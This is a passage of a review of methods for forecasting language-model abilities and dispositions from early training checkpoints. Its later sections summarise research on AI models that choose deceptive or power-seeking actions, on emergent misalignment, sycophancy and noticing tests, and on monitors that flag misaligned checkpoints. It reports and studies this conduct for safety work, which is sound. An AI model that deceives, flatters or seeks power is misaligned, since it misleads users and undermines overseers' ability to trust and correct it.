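Some researchers also read internal measurements at the moment of grokking and treat them as a description of the finished network. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested this for effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a weight matrix uses:

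effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the matrix's squared size that lies along direction i. If the squared size is split equally among ten directions, the effective rank is 10, and it falls as more of the squared size concentrates in a few of them.

In small networks without attention, the effective rank of the input layer was typically three to five times as high at grokking as after much longer training. In a transformer, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. Two networks trained with different limits on the size of their weights had similar ranks at grokking, about 46 and 48, but one ended at 42 and the other at 12.

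Truong did not test whether ILDR or any other signal forecasts grokking, so these results don't count against the lead times. But they limit what a forecaster can conclude from an alarm, because even if the alarm correctly predicts that the network will generalize, the network's internal structure at that moment may be very different from its final structure.

### Whether pretraining contains anything similar

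The largest network in Xu's experiments had about 1.5 million parameters, and Xu lists billion-parameter language models as untested. Grokking experiments also repeat a small dataset many times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* reports that with enough data the gap between training and test loss disappears, so there is no delay for a precursor to predict.

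In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence of grokking in real applications. They think explaining such effects in isolation is an inefficient way to learn about deep learning in general, though they don't object to studying grokking.

*Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports something similar in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that trained on its data in a single pass. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The loss on different groups of training texts leveled off at different times, and performance on related tests kept improving afterwards. The paper calls this local grokking because the whole model does not generalize at a single moment.

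They also tracked which experts each text passed through. After the loss on a text had leveled off, its route became simpler and more like the routes of other texts. These changes correlated with improvement on tests, and measuring them takes only training data, so the signal does well on the third requirement. It could let a developer monitor a model without running tests. But the researchers compared routes and test scores over the same stretch of a single run, so they have not yet shown that the signal can forecast later scores.

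The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Local grokking lacks the most striking feature of the arithmetic experiments, a long period of chance accuracy followed by a sudden jump to near-perfect accuracy. So a developer who accepts the OLMoE result has no reason to expect a method designed to predict that jump to work in pretraining.

### Breakthroughs that the average hides

Pretraining may still include many sudden changes too small to see in the overall loss. Suppose the training text has 100 equal groups of examples, and the loss on each group drops suddenly by 2 at some point in the run. Each drop lowers the average by only 0.02. If the drops come at different times, the average falls smoothly even though the model learned each group suddenly.

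Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. Splitting the loss by example can miss them, because learning one thing can lower an example's loss while another change raises it. Their method, POLCA, also splits each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways over training. In arithmetic and in ordinary language, many of the groups corresponded to recognizable skills, with jumps that the average loss hid.

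The researchers found these breakthroughs after they had happened. POLCA forms its groups from the training history, so it can identify a jump only once there are checkpoints on both sides of it. To use it for forecasting, a developer would have to take the groups from a finished run and follow them in a new one. The groups may carry over, since Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens jumped in similar ways across five runs of a small model. But the jump in a group's loss may be the moment the model learns the skill, so a developer would still need an earlier signal to predict it, and would have to check how often that signal appears in groups that never jump.

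## Why an early checkpoint can misrepresent the finished model

All of these forecasting methods measure checkpoints, and a checkpoint can misrepresent the run it comes from. The developer may have saved it while the learning rate was still high, or at a step where its scores happened to be unusually good. The run itself may be unusual for its size. The developer may also change the training data later, and an early checkpoint can't reflect data the model hasn't trained on yet.

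### A learning rate that has not yet fallen

At a high learning rate, each update moves the weights a long way, so they keep overshooting the values that would give the lowest loss. When the developer lowers the rate, the weights settle and the loss drops. A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore tends to score worse than a model that completed its learning-rate schedule on the same amount of text.

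Many developers, including Pythia's, use a cosine schedule. If the rate falls to zero by the end, then after a brief warm-up it is roughly

rate = ½ × peak × (1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the current step and T is the planned final step. After 40 billion tokens, a run planned for 40 billion has reached a rate of zero. A run planned for 160 billion is a quarter of the way through, and its rate is still 85 percent of the peak.

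In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the difference this makes. They took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run and compared them with models trained for exactly 20 and 40 billion tokens. They gave each model six multiple-choice tests of general ability, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. A problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. The scores are percentages.

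| Model | General tests | MATH, level 1 | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The checkpoints were only 0.3 to 0.4 points behind on the general tests, but on the math problems, the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens solved little more than half as many as the complete run. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, the checkpoints' math scores fell while the complete runs' scores hardly changed, so someone extrapolating from the two checkpoints would have wrongly forecast a decline.

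The learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Qi and colleagues also mention data repetition as something the checkpoints missed, and their comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the learning rate.

A developer can correct for the learning-rate schedule by copying a checkpoint, training the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate, and then testing it. The original run continues at the high rate. The copy's decay imitates the end of a run that keeps the rate constant for most of training, as in Apertus. If the decay takes a tenth as many tokens as the checkpoint has used, testing the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens would take about 2 billion more, or just over 1 percent of the 160-billion-token run.

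Qi and colleagues did not try this on their own checkpoints, so their results don't show how much of the gap it would close. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets improves a language model. They trained pairs of models, with and without the warm-up, for 12 combinations of model size and training data, and lowered the learning rate over the last tenth of each run.

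In 10 of the 12 pairs, the model with the higher average score on general tests over five checkpoints before the learning rate fell also scored higher at the end. A developer can therefore often choose between two recipes by comparing checkpoints saved at the same learning rate. But to predict a final score, the developer also has to estimate how much the model will gain when the rate falls.

### Scores that fluctuate between checkpoints

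Even when the learning rate is the same, a model's score can rise at one checkpoint and fall at the next. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and computer code. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores fluctuated throughout training in eight of nine task categories, all except machine translation. The model kept switching between right and wrong answers on many questions, even late in the run.

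They measured the fluctuation as the average change in score from one checkpoint to the next:

fluctuation = average of |score at checkpoint t + 1 − score at checkpoint t|

Over the last fifth of training, this problem did not consistently shrink as models got larger, so developers of large models can't assume that it will go away.

Extrapolation magnifies these errors. Suppose a developer tests checkpoints at 10 and 20 percent of a run and draws a straight line through the two scores against the logarithm of compute. The end of the run is 2.3 times as far beyond the second checkpoint as the second is beyond the first. If each score has an independent random error of typical size σ, the forecast has an error of

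σ × √(3.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 4σ

An error of one point in the measurements becomes an error of about four points in the forecast.

Nishida and colleagues tested two remedies. Checkpoint averaging takes the mean of each weight over the last several checkpoints and tests the resulting model. An ensemble takes the most common answer among the checkpoints, so it requires running every checkpoint and works only when there are a few fixed options.

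Both methods reduced the fluctuation. Without them, the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score averaged 0.477 over the last fifth of training, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Averaging the weights reduced the standard deviation to 0.004 and raised the score to 0.483 for some choices of how many checkpoints to average. It probably raised the score by canceling some of the overshooting, as a lower learning rate does.

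Averaging checkpoints can make a skill that appears suddenly seem to emerge later or more gradually than it did, because the average still includes checkpoints from before the jump. If a developer fits a curve to averaged checkpoints, comparing the forecast with a single final checkpoint can also be misleading, because that checkpoint has its own random error.

Noise matters more on some tests than on others. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their 12 pairs on BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They calculated the effect of the warm-up both from the final checkpoint alone and from the average of six checkpoints in the second half of training.

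In 6 of the 12 pairs, the warm-up helped according to one estimate and harmed according to the other. In one of these pairs, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points, but the average across the six checkpoints showed a loss of 0.3, and the warm-up helped at only two of them. For the average score on ten general tests, the two estimates always had the same direction.

In a longer run, with 3 billion parameters and ordinary web text, the measured effect of the warm-up on BLiMP went from a gain of 3.0 points after 21 billion tokens to a loss of 2.2 after 63 billion and a loss of 15.5 after 100 billion. The average gain on the general tests stayed between 0.7 and 1.6 points throughout. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from a single checkpoint whether a difference of a few points on BLiMP is real, because the variation within a run is larger.

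### Runs that differ only in their seed

The random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. To measure its effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds each in *PolyPythias*. Including the originals, they had 50 runs.

Models of the same size usually ended with similar accuracy and developed their internal representations of grammar and meaning along similar paths. The researchers sorted each run's checkpoints into five states, based on statistics of the weights such as their overall size and variance. The 160-million-parameter runs entered the last state at about step 100,000 of 143,000, give or take 1,600 steps.

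Their answers to individual questions agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Late in training, models with different seeds agreed with each other on two sets of science questions with a κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, this means they gave the same answer to about 62 percent. A checkpoint at step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through a run, also had a κ of about 0.5 with the finished model from the same run. By this measure, the checkpoint predicted the finished model's individual answers no better than another finished model with a different seed did.

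In two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, the loss spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. The stable runs passed through the five states in order. The two outliers entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to the first. They began to deviate long before their test scores fell.

Van der Wal and colleagues could not use this apparent warning sign to forecast final accuracy early. The number of checkpoints a 410-million-parameter run spent in each state explained 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy, but only when they counted checkpoints from nearly the whole run. A reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The close fit also depends heavily on the two outliers. For the 160-million-parameter models, none of which went wrong, the same method explained only 3 percent.

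The random seed matters more near the point where an ability emerges, because training runs there can split into clusters that behave differently. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues for this. They also cite work that links the clusters to different internal mechanisms and to separate low regions of the loss surface. Only some of the smallest Pythia models learned to copy repeated sequences, which is consistent with this kind of split.

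When training runs split into clusters, their average score can be a poor forecast for any single run. Suppose seven runs in ten learn a skill and reach 80 percent accuracy, while the other three stay at 30 percent. The average is 65 percent, which no run scores. A more useful forecast gives a 70 percent chance of learning the skill and the expected score in each case.

A developer can estimate those chances by training several small models with different seeds. Repeating a run can also show that an apparently consistent result was partly luck. In all 12 of Yamaguchi and colleagues' original pairs, the warm-up improved the model's ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text. When they retrained one pair with two new seeds, the improvement appeared with only one of them.

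Few developers can afford to repeat their largest run. A forecast based on that run's own checkpoints has an advantage over a timetable based on other runs, because the checkpoints already reflect the run's initial weights and the data it has trained on so far. But the largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million parameters, so we can't tell from them how often much larger runs become outliers.

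### Data and recipes that change

When developers train a model in stages, as with Olmo 3, an early checkpoint may predict how the model would turn out if the first stage continued, even though the developers plan to train it quite differently in later stages.

Qi and colleagues show how much a late change can matter. They took a one-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text and trained copies of it on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same number of examples and tested it on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, a grade-school math test.

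| Additional training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| 50 billion tokens of math | 19.3% |
| 48.4 billion of math, 1.6 billion of web text | 16.2% |
| 42 billion of math, 8 billion of web text | 21.0% |
| 34 billion of math, 16 billion of web text | 15.2% |

The same checkpoint led to final scores between 6 and 21 percent, depending on the training that followed. No measurement of the checkpoint could have shown how the developer would choose to continue training. The differences among the four mixtures are harder to interpret. Accuracy falls, rises and falls again as the share of web text grows, which suggests some of the variation is noise.

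The extra math also made the models worse on general tests, although mixing in web text limited the damage. A forecast that ignores the extra math could therefore be too low for math and too high for general ability. Without the math data, reinforcement learning sometimes made the fine-tuned model worse, and its benefit grew as the amount of math increased.

A developer who already knows the later data can partly remedy the problem by training a copy of the early checkpoint on the planned mixture while lowering the learning rate. A short test may still miss most of the effect. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on math tests was about 5 percent after 2 billion tokens of math and reached 12 percent only after 32 billion. The developer should also tell forecasters about planned changes, since the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 could predict the effects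 of a code change when told about it in advance.

Changes between generations of models cause a different problem, because anyone who applies a rule fitted to past runs assumes that the next run will resemble them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining losses for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code.

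Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Extending the old line from February to November 2026 would have given a fall of about 0.017. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, equal to about five years of progress at the old rate. The curve OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss implies that loss falls more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate, so an acceleration means that compute grew faster, the training recipe improved, or both.

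These figures show how quickly a rule based on past models can go out of date, but they compare different models by release date, so they don't show that any forecast from early checkpoints failed. What to expect next depends on the reason for the break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research and extra computing capacity at once. If so, the faster pace may be temporary, and a forecaster who switches to the new line could overestimate progress instead of underestimating it.

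Rules that connect loss to ability can also stop holding, and developers may soon rely on them for safety. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A better post-training recipe could therefore produce a more capable assistant at the same loss. A change of data can also shift the loss at which an ability emerges, as the two versions of OpenLLaMA showed.

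Developers can guard against rules that no longer hold by checking them against the new run's first measurements and giving those measurements more weight when the two disagree. Li and Liu's forecast for the large Marin run used such measurements and was more accurate than a scaling law that didn't.

The four sources of error do the most damage to different kinds of forecast.

| Source of error | Forecasts it harms most | Likely mistake |
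|---|---|---|
| Learning rate still high | Final test scores extrapolated from mid-run checkpoints | Predicting too low a score |
| Noise between checkpoints | Small differences between models, and curves fitted to only a few checkpoints | Getting the direction or slope wrong |
| Random seed | Whether and when one run will learn a narrow skill | Treating one of several possible outcomes as certain |
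| Later data or a new recipe | Memorization of later texts, abilities that depend on later data, and timetables based on past runs | Missing the change or getting its timing wrong |

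## Whether safety-relevant dispositions can be seen coming

Changes late in a run can make any forecast wrong, but they matter most for dispositions, which post-training can still reshape. Models have been found to learn many skills in a similar order. If dispositions also appeared at predictable points in that order, a developer could still get a warning from early checkpoints by watching for whatever usually comes before a dangerous disposition. Suppose that every past model that became willing to deceive its users had, much earlier in pretraining, begun to write AI characters who hide their mistakes. A developer who noticed such characters in a new run would have weeks to change the data or prepare tests.

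The argument has four premises:

1. Developers can measure the disposition in a model that only predicts text.
2. The disposition has a stable place in the order in which models develop.
3. Something specific to the disposition appears earlier, and seldom appears in runs that turn out harmless.
4. The disposition survives post-training.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used early pretraining checkpoints to forecast a disposition and then checked the forecast against the finished model. The evidence on the assumptions behind such a forecast comes from studies that traced dispositions through completed runs and from fine-tuning experiments.

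### The abilities that a harmful disposition needs

To deceive its developers for long, a model has to keep track of what they know, plan several steps ahead and notice when they are testing it. Developers can score these abilities like any others, so the methods for forecasting test scores and emergence points should apply to them, with the same errors. If a forecast correctly predicts that a model will lack one of these abilities, the model won't be able to deceive its developers for long, whatever its disposition.

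The presence of the abilities is much weaker evidence. A model also needs them to write a detective story or to guess how a reader will misunderstand an instruction, so most capable models will probably acquire them.

A disposition can also form before the abilities that would make it dangerous. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on written scenarios in which an AI could deceive people or seek power. The models often picked the harmful action, although they lacked the skills needed to carry it out, such as using tools. A developer can therefore use a forecast of abilities to estimate when a disposition could start to do damage, but not to predict whether the model will have it.

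### Measuring a disposition in a text predictor

Social bias is one of the easier dispositions to measure in an early checkpoint. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it with pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model favors the stereotype, so a model with no preference scores 50 percent. The model doesn't have to answer a question, so the researchers could test every checkpoint. On a test that does require answers, early checkpoints often failed to give a valid one, even after five solved examples.

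Scores of this kind can still be unreliable. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia's scores on CrowS-Pairs, one of the same two tests, moved noisily between checkpoints, and they left open whether the model's bias was really changing or the test was poor.

Deception and malice are harder to measure in a model that only continues text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) therefore prompted the model with a description of someone called Alex who intends to cause harm, then asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbor's lost wallet. A second language model scored how evil each continuation was.

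This measures the checkpoint's ability to portray an evil character, which doesn't imply a disposition to be evil. When base models were given neutral prompts that didn't describe an evil character, their answers scored an average of only 1.6 out of 100 for evil.

Tice and colleagues came closer to the disposition itself by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. Each of their 4,174 questions offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The score reflects what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which is a reasonable stand-in for how the later assistant will behave. But they added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of training to teach the models the format. An earlier checkpoint that hasn't seen those questions might get a meaningless score.

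Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, designed a test that works on most checkpoints. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each trial, a user describes an action and asks whether it was wrong. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The measure is

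yielding = chance of changing the verdict after disagreement − chance of changing it after a neutral remark

The subtraction matters because some checkpoints change their verdicts even without pressure. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed its verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark.

Developers can therefore measure some dispositions before post-training. But all of these tests are short and artificial, and none measures whether a model would deceive its developers over a long task.

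### When dispositions appear

Yahia and colleagues found that social bias appears early. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the bias score rose most steeply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and then changed little, even during post-training. The researchers think models learn stereotypes as a side effect of learning which words occur together. From step 2,000 on, the models tended to favor the stereotypes that were common in their training data.

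Bias appears at a similar point in training across random seeds, but the strength of particular biases varies. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model on two bias tests. At the end of training, the overall score on one test varied by 3.9 percentage points, while the score for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Seeds that scored well on one test were not the best on the other. A developer can expect a new model to become biased early, but can't predict from other runs how strong each bias will be.

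Sycophancy does not emerge at a consistent point in training. Huang and Cai measured yielding at 741 checkpoints from 30 series of models. Each series ends with a released assistant and starts with a base model or, often, a checkpoint from early pretraining. In Olmo 3, yielding jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developers began to mix instruction examples into the training data. K2-Horizon, another open model, already yielded at its first published checkpoint. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, yielding showed no lasting trend during pretraining and was only 10 points at the end of it, then rose to 27 points after fine-tuning on example answers.

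The training data seem to explain much of the difference. A developer who measured Olmo 3 at the end of its first stage and assumed no change would have been wrong by 35 points soon afterwards. Checking when instruction data would enter the run might have given a better forecast, but that forecast would rest on the training plan rather than on an order of development.

### Misalignment that comes after the task

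Fine-tuning gives a clearer test of order, because researchers know which data cause the problem and can repeat the run. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved a checkpoint every few steps. They compared each model's answers on 240 unrelated prompts with those of a copy fine-tuned on secure code.

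Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did so with one. In those seven runs, the model had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task (range 75 to 100 percent) by the last checkpoint at which it was no worse than its twin. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40 and had not yet become misaligned, but its behavior then deteriorated sharply.

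Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid most of this misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven cases, stopping in time preserved at least 90 percent of task performance.

The same result is discouraging for forecasters. At step 8, a fifth of the way through training, all seven runs that would become misaligned still looked clean, so passing a check at that point would not lower a run's estimated risk. About 28 percent of the runs on insecure code ended up misaligned, and the share among runs that passed the check would be at least as high. In the memorization study, by contrast, a clean check at least halved the risk, because the early checkpoint already reproduced half of the texts that mattered.

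The order in which a model learns the narrow task and becomes broadly misaligned also depends on the training data. Twelve models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice all became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6 percent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a "Solve-Then-Generalize" pattern, in which the model masters the narrow task before the bad behavior spreads beyond it, and a "Generalize-First" pattern, in which the two develop together. They suspect that the bad behavior spreads sooner when the training data resemble the test, since careless advice to patients is close to questions about harm. They can't yet predict which pattern a given model will follow.

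A developer can't safely replace the large model with a small one in such a test either. Among models trained on insecure code, only those with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned consistently. Small details of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

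### Looking for something earlier

A developer who can't rely on behavior might look inside the network. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 write both as a character with a trait and as one with the opposite trait, and recorded the network's internal activity each time. The difference between the two averages is a *persona vector*:

v = average activity when showing the trait − average activity when showing the opposite

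Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v to the network's activations while it generates text strengthens the trait. The researchers could build working vectors for evil and sycophancy after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. The vectors may form even sooner, but earlier checkpoints could not write coherently enough to test this. Vectors from very early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation).

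A vector for evil probably can't be used to distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones, even though it is early, specific to a trait and durable, as an ideal precursor would be. A model needs some representation of evil to predict crime novels and news reports, so nearly every model is likely to have one. Both models in the study had a working vector for evil, and neither developer would take that as a sign that the assistant will be evil. The vector most resembles one early signal in grokking, the rise in curvature, which also occurred in networks that never generalized.

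The vectors for evil in Apertus were an exception to this durability. Those taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

*Trait-space* monitoring uses similar vectors but does test for false alarms. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, chose seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Before fine-tuning, they found the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to each one. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they measured how far the activity had moved:

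drift along trait t = (activity now − activity before fine-tuning) · d_t

Here d_t is the direction for trait t. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs turned the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6 percent.

The researchers tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. Many of the safe checkpoints came from runs on number sequences that other researchers had designed to cause misalignment, but that didn't cause it in these models.

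These figures are far better than those of any grokking alarm, but they mostly describe how well the method recognizes a checkpoint that is already misaligned. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off at or before the checkpoint where the rate of misaligned answers passed 6 percent. This count includes both alarms that gave advance notice and alarms that came at the same checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the alarm, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioral test.

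Using this method in pretraining would be difficult. The researchers calibrated it separately for each model using finished fine-tuning runs, some of which produced misaligned models. To do the same for pretraining, a developer would need several complete runs, including some that produced a harmful disposition. The method also relies on the model already understanding instructions such as "You have no safety constraints", and an early checkpoint doesn't understand them.

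### What pretraining leaves behind

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence that pretraining can shape a disposition in the finished assistant. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI, including science fiction and papers about its dangers. To test this, they compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly for one model and well for the other.

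The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The added documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
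| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not extend to other scenarios. With two options per question, a model with no preference would score 50 percent, so a score of 51 percent doesn't show that the model leans toward misaligned actions.

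All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences. When Tice and colleagues tested them again with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, a large difference from pretraining remained. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

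The smaller difference reversed after post-training. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI went from the worst of the four to better than the one trained on ordinary text. A developer who ranked these two models by their scores at the end of pretraining would have picked the wrong one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for part of the reversal.

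In models without post-training, documents about AI behavior had a larger effect when they were added only in the last 9 percent or the last 1 percent of training than when they were spread over the whole run. After post-training, the model that trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time. The model that trained on them only at the very end did so 15.2 percent of the time, with about a tenth as many artificial tokens. Some late additions of documents about badly behaved AI caused an increase in misaligned choices that lasted through post-training, while adding them throughout training did not.

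Timing therefore matters less than we would expect if these dispositions formed early. A checkpoint from 90 percent of the way through training could lead to an assistant that scores 34 percent or to a much better one, depending on half a billion tokens it has not yet seen.

Some dispositions added late in training do not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that link good AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect may have faded because the documents came to only about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used in their shortest treatment.

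### Equal scores and different responses to training

Two models can behave the same way at the end of pretraining and still react differently to the same post-training. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) showed this in two-layer transformers that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the preceding examples. One group of models trained on an equal mixture of the two tasks throughout. The other began with 90 percent of one task and gradually moved to an equal mixture.

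The researchers then kept only the networks that had learned both tasks to at least 90 percent accuracy, and trained them to refuse one task while continuing to do the other. Networks from the uneven schedule learned to refuse only the intended task, but those from the even schedule also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep doing.

The reason was their internal structure. Disabling attention in the second layer cut the even group's accuracy on both tasks, to 52 and 43 percent. In the uneven group, it cut accuracy on one task to 2 percent and left the other at 99 percent. The uneven group used largely separate circuits for the two tasks, so training could change one without disturbing the other.

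These networks are tiny, and copying symbols is very different from deception. But the result shows why a behavioral test at the end of pretraining may not be enough to predict the outcome of safety training. Two models that are equally likely to help with a dangerous request could respond differently to refusal training, and a developer would have to study their circuits to predict the difference.

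The pretraining data can have a similar delayed effect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks, each with one answer labeled aligned and another labeled misaligned. They next trained the models to give only aligned answers, then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers to one task. When that task was hard, the misalignment spread more widely if the pretraining data had contained more misaligned answers, so the earlier safety training had not removed the data's influence.

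### How much sycophancy carries over

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on three open models after each stage of training. They used three tests, which measured whether the model drops a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's stated opinions, and whether it flatters users who ask for personal advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

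| Test | Model | Before post-training | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 45.7% |
| Adopting the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Flattery in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 86.8% |
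| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.0% |

Most of the change happened during fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training. Sycophancy rose on some tests and fell on others, but on each test all three models moved in the same direction.

That regularity is enough for a crude forecast, which adds the average change in the other two models to a model's score before post-training. Across the three models, this forecast misses the final score by an average of 0.9 points on opinions, 4.7 on flattery and 7.6 on dropping correct answers. Averaging only the other two models' final scores misses by 1.2, 8.4 and 15.8 points. The score at the end of pretraining therefore seems to help, though three models are far too few to be sure. The forecast also requires a complete pretraining run, so it would not save a developer any pretraining compute.

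Huang and Cai's larger study supports the same cautious conclusion about averages. The rate of yielding typically rose or fell by 11 percentage points between the end of pretraining and the finished assistant.

They also asked a harder question, which is whether a checkpoint can reveal *where* the assistant will yield. For each of 240 moral questions, they calculated how strongly pressure moved the model, and used a checkpoint's pattern to predict the assistant's. Some questions are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they counted only the improvement over a prediction based on the checkpoint's unpressured answers:

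gain = 1 − (error with the pressure pattern added / error with unpressured answers only)

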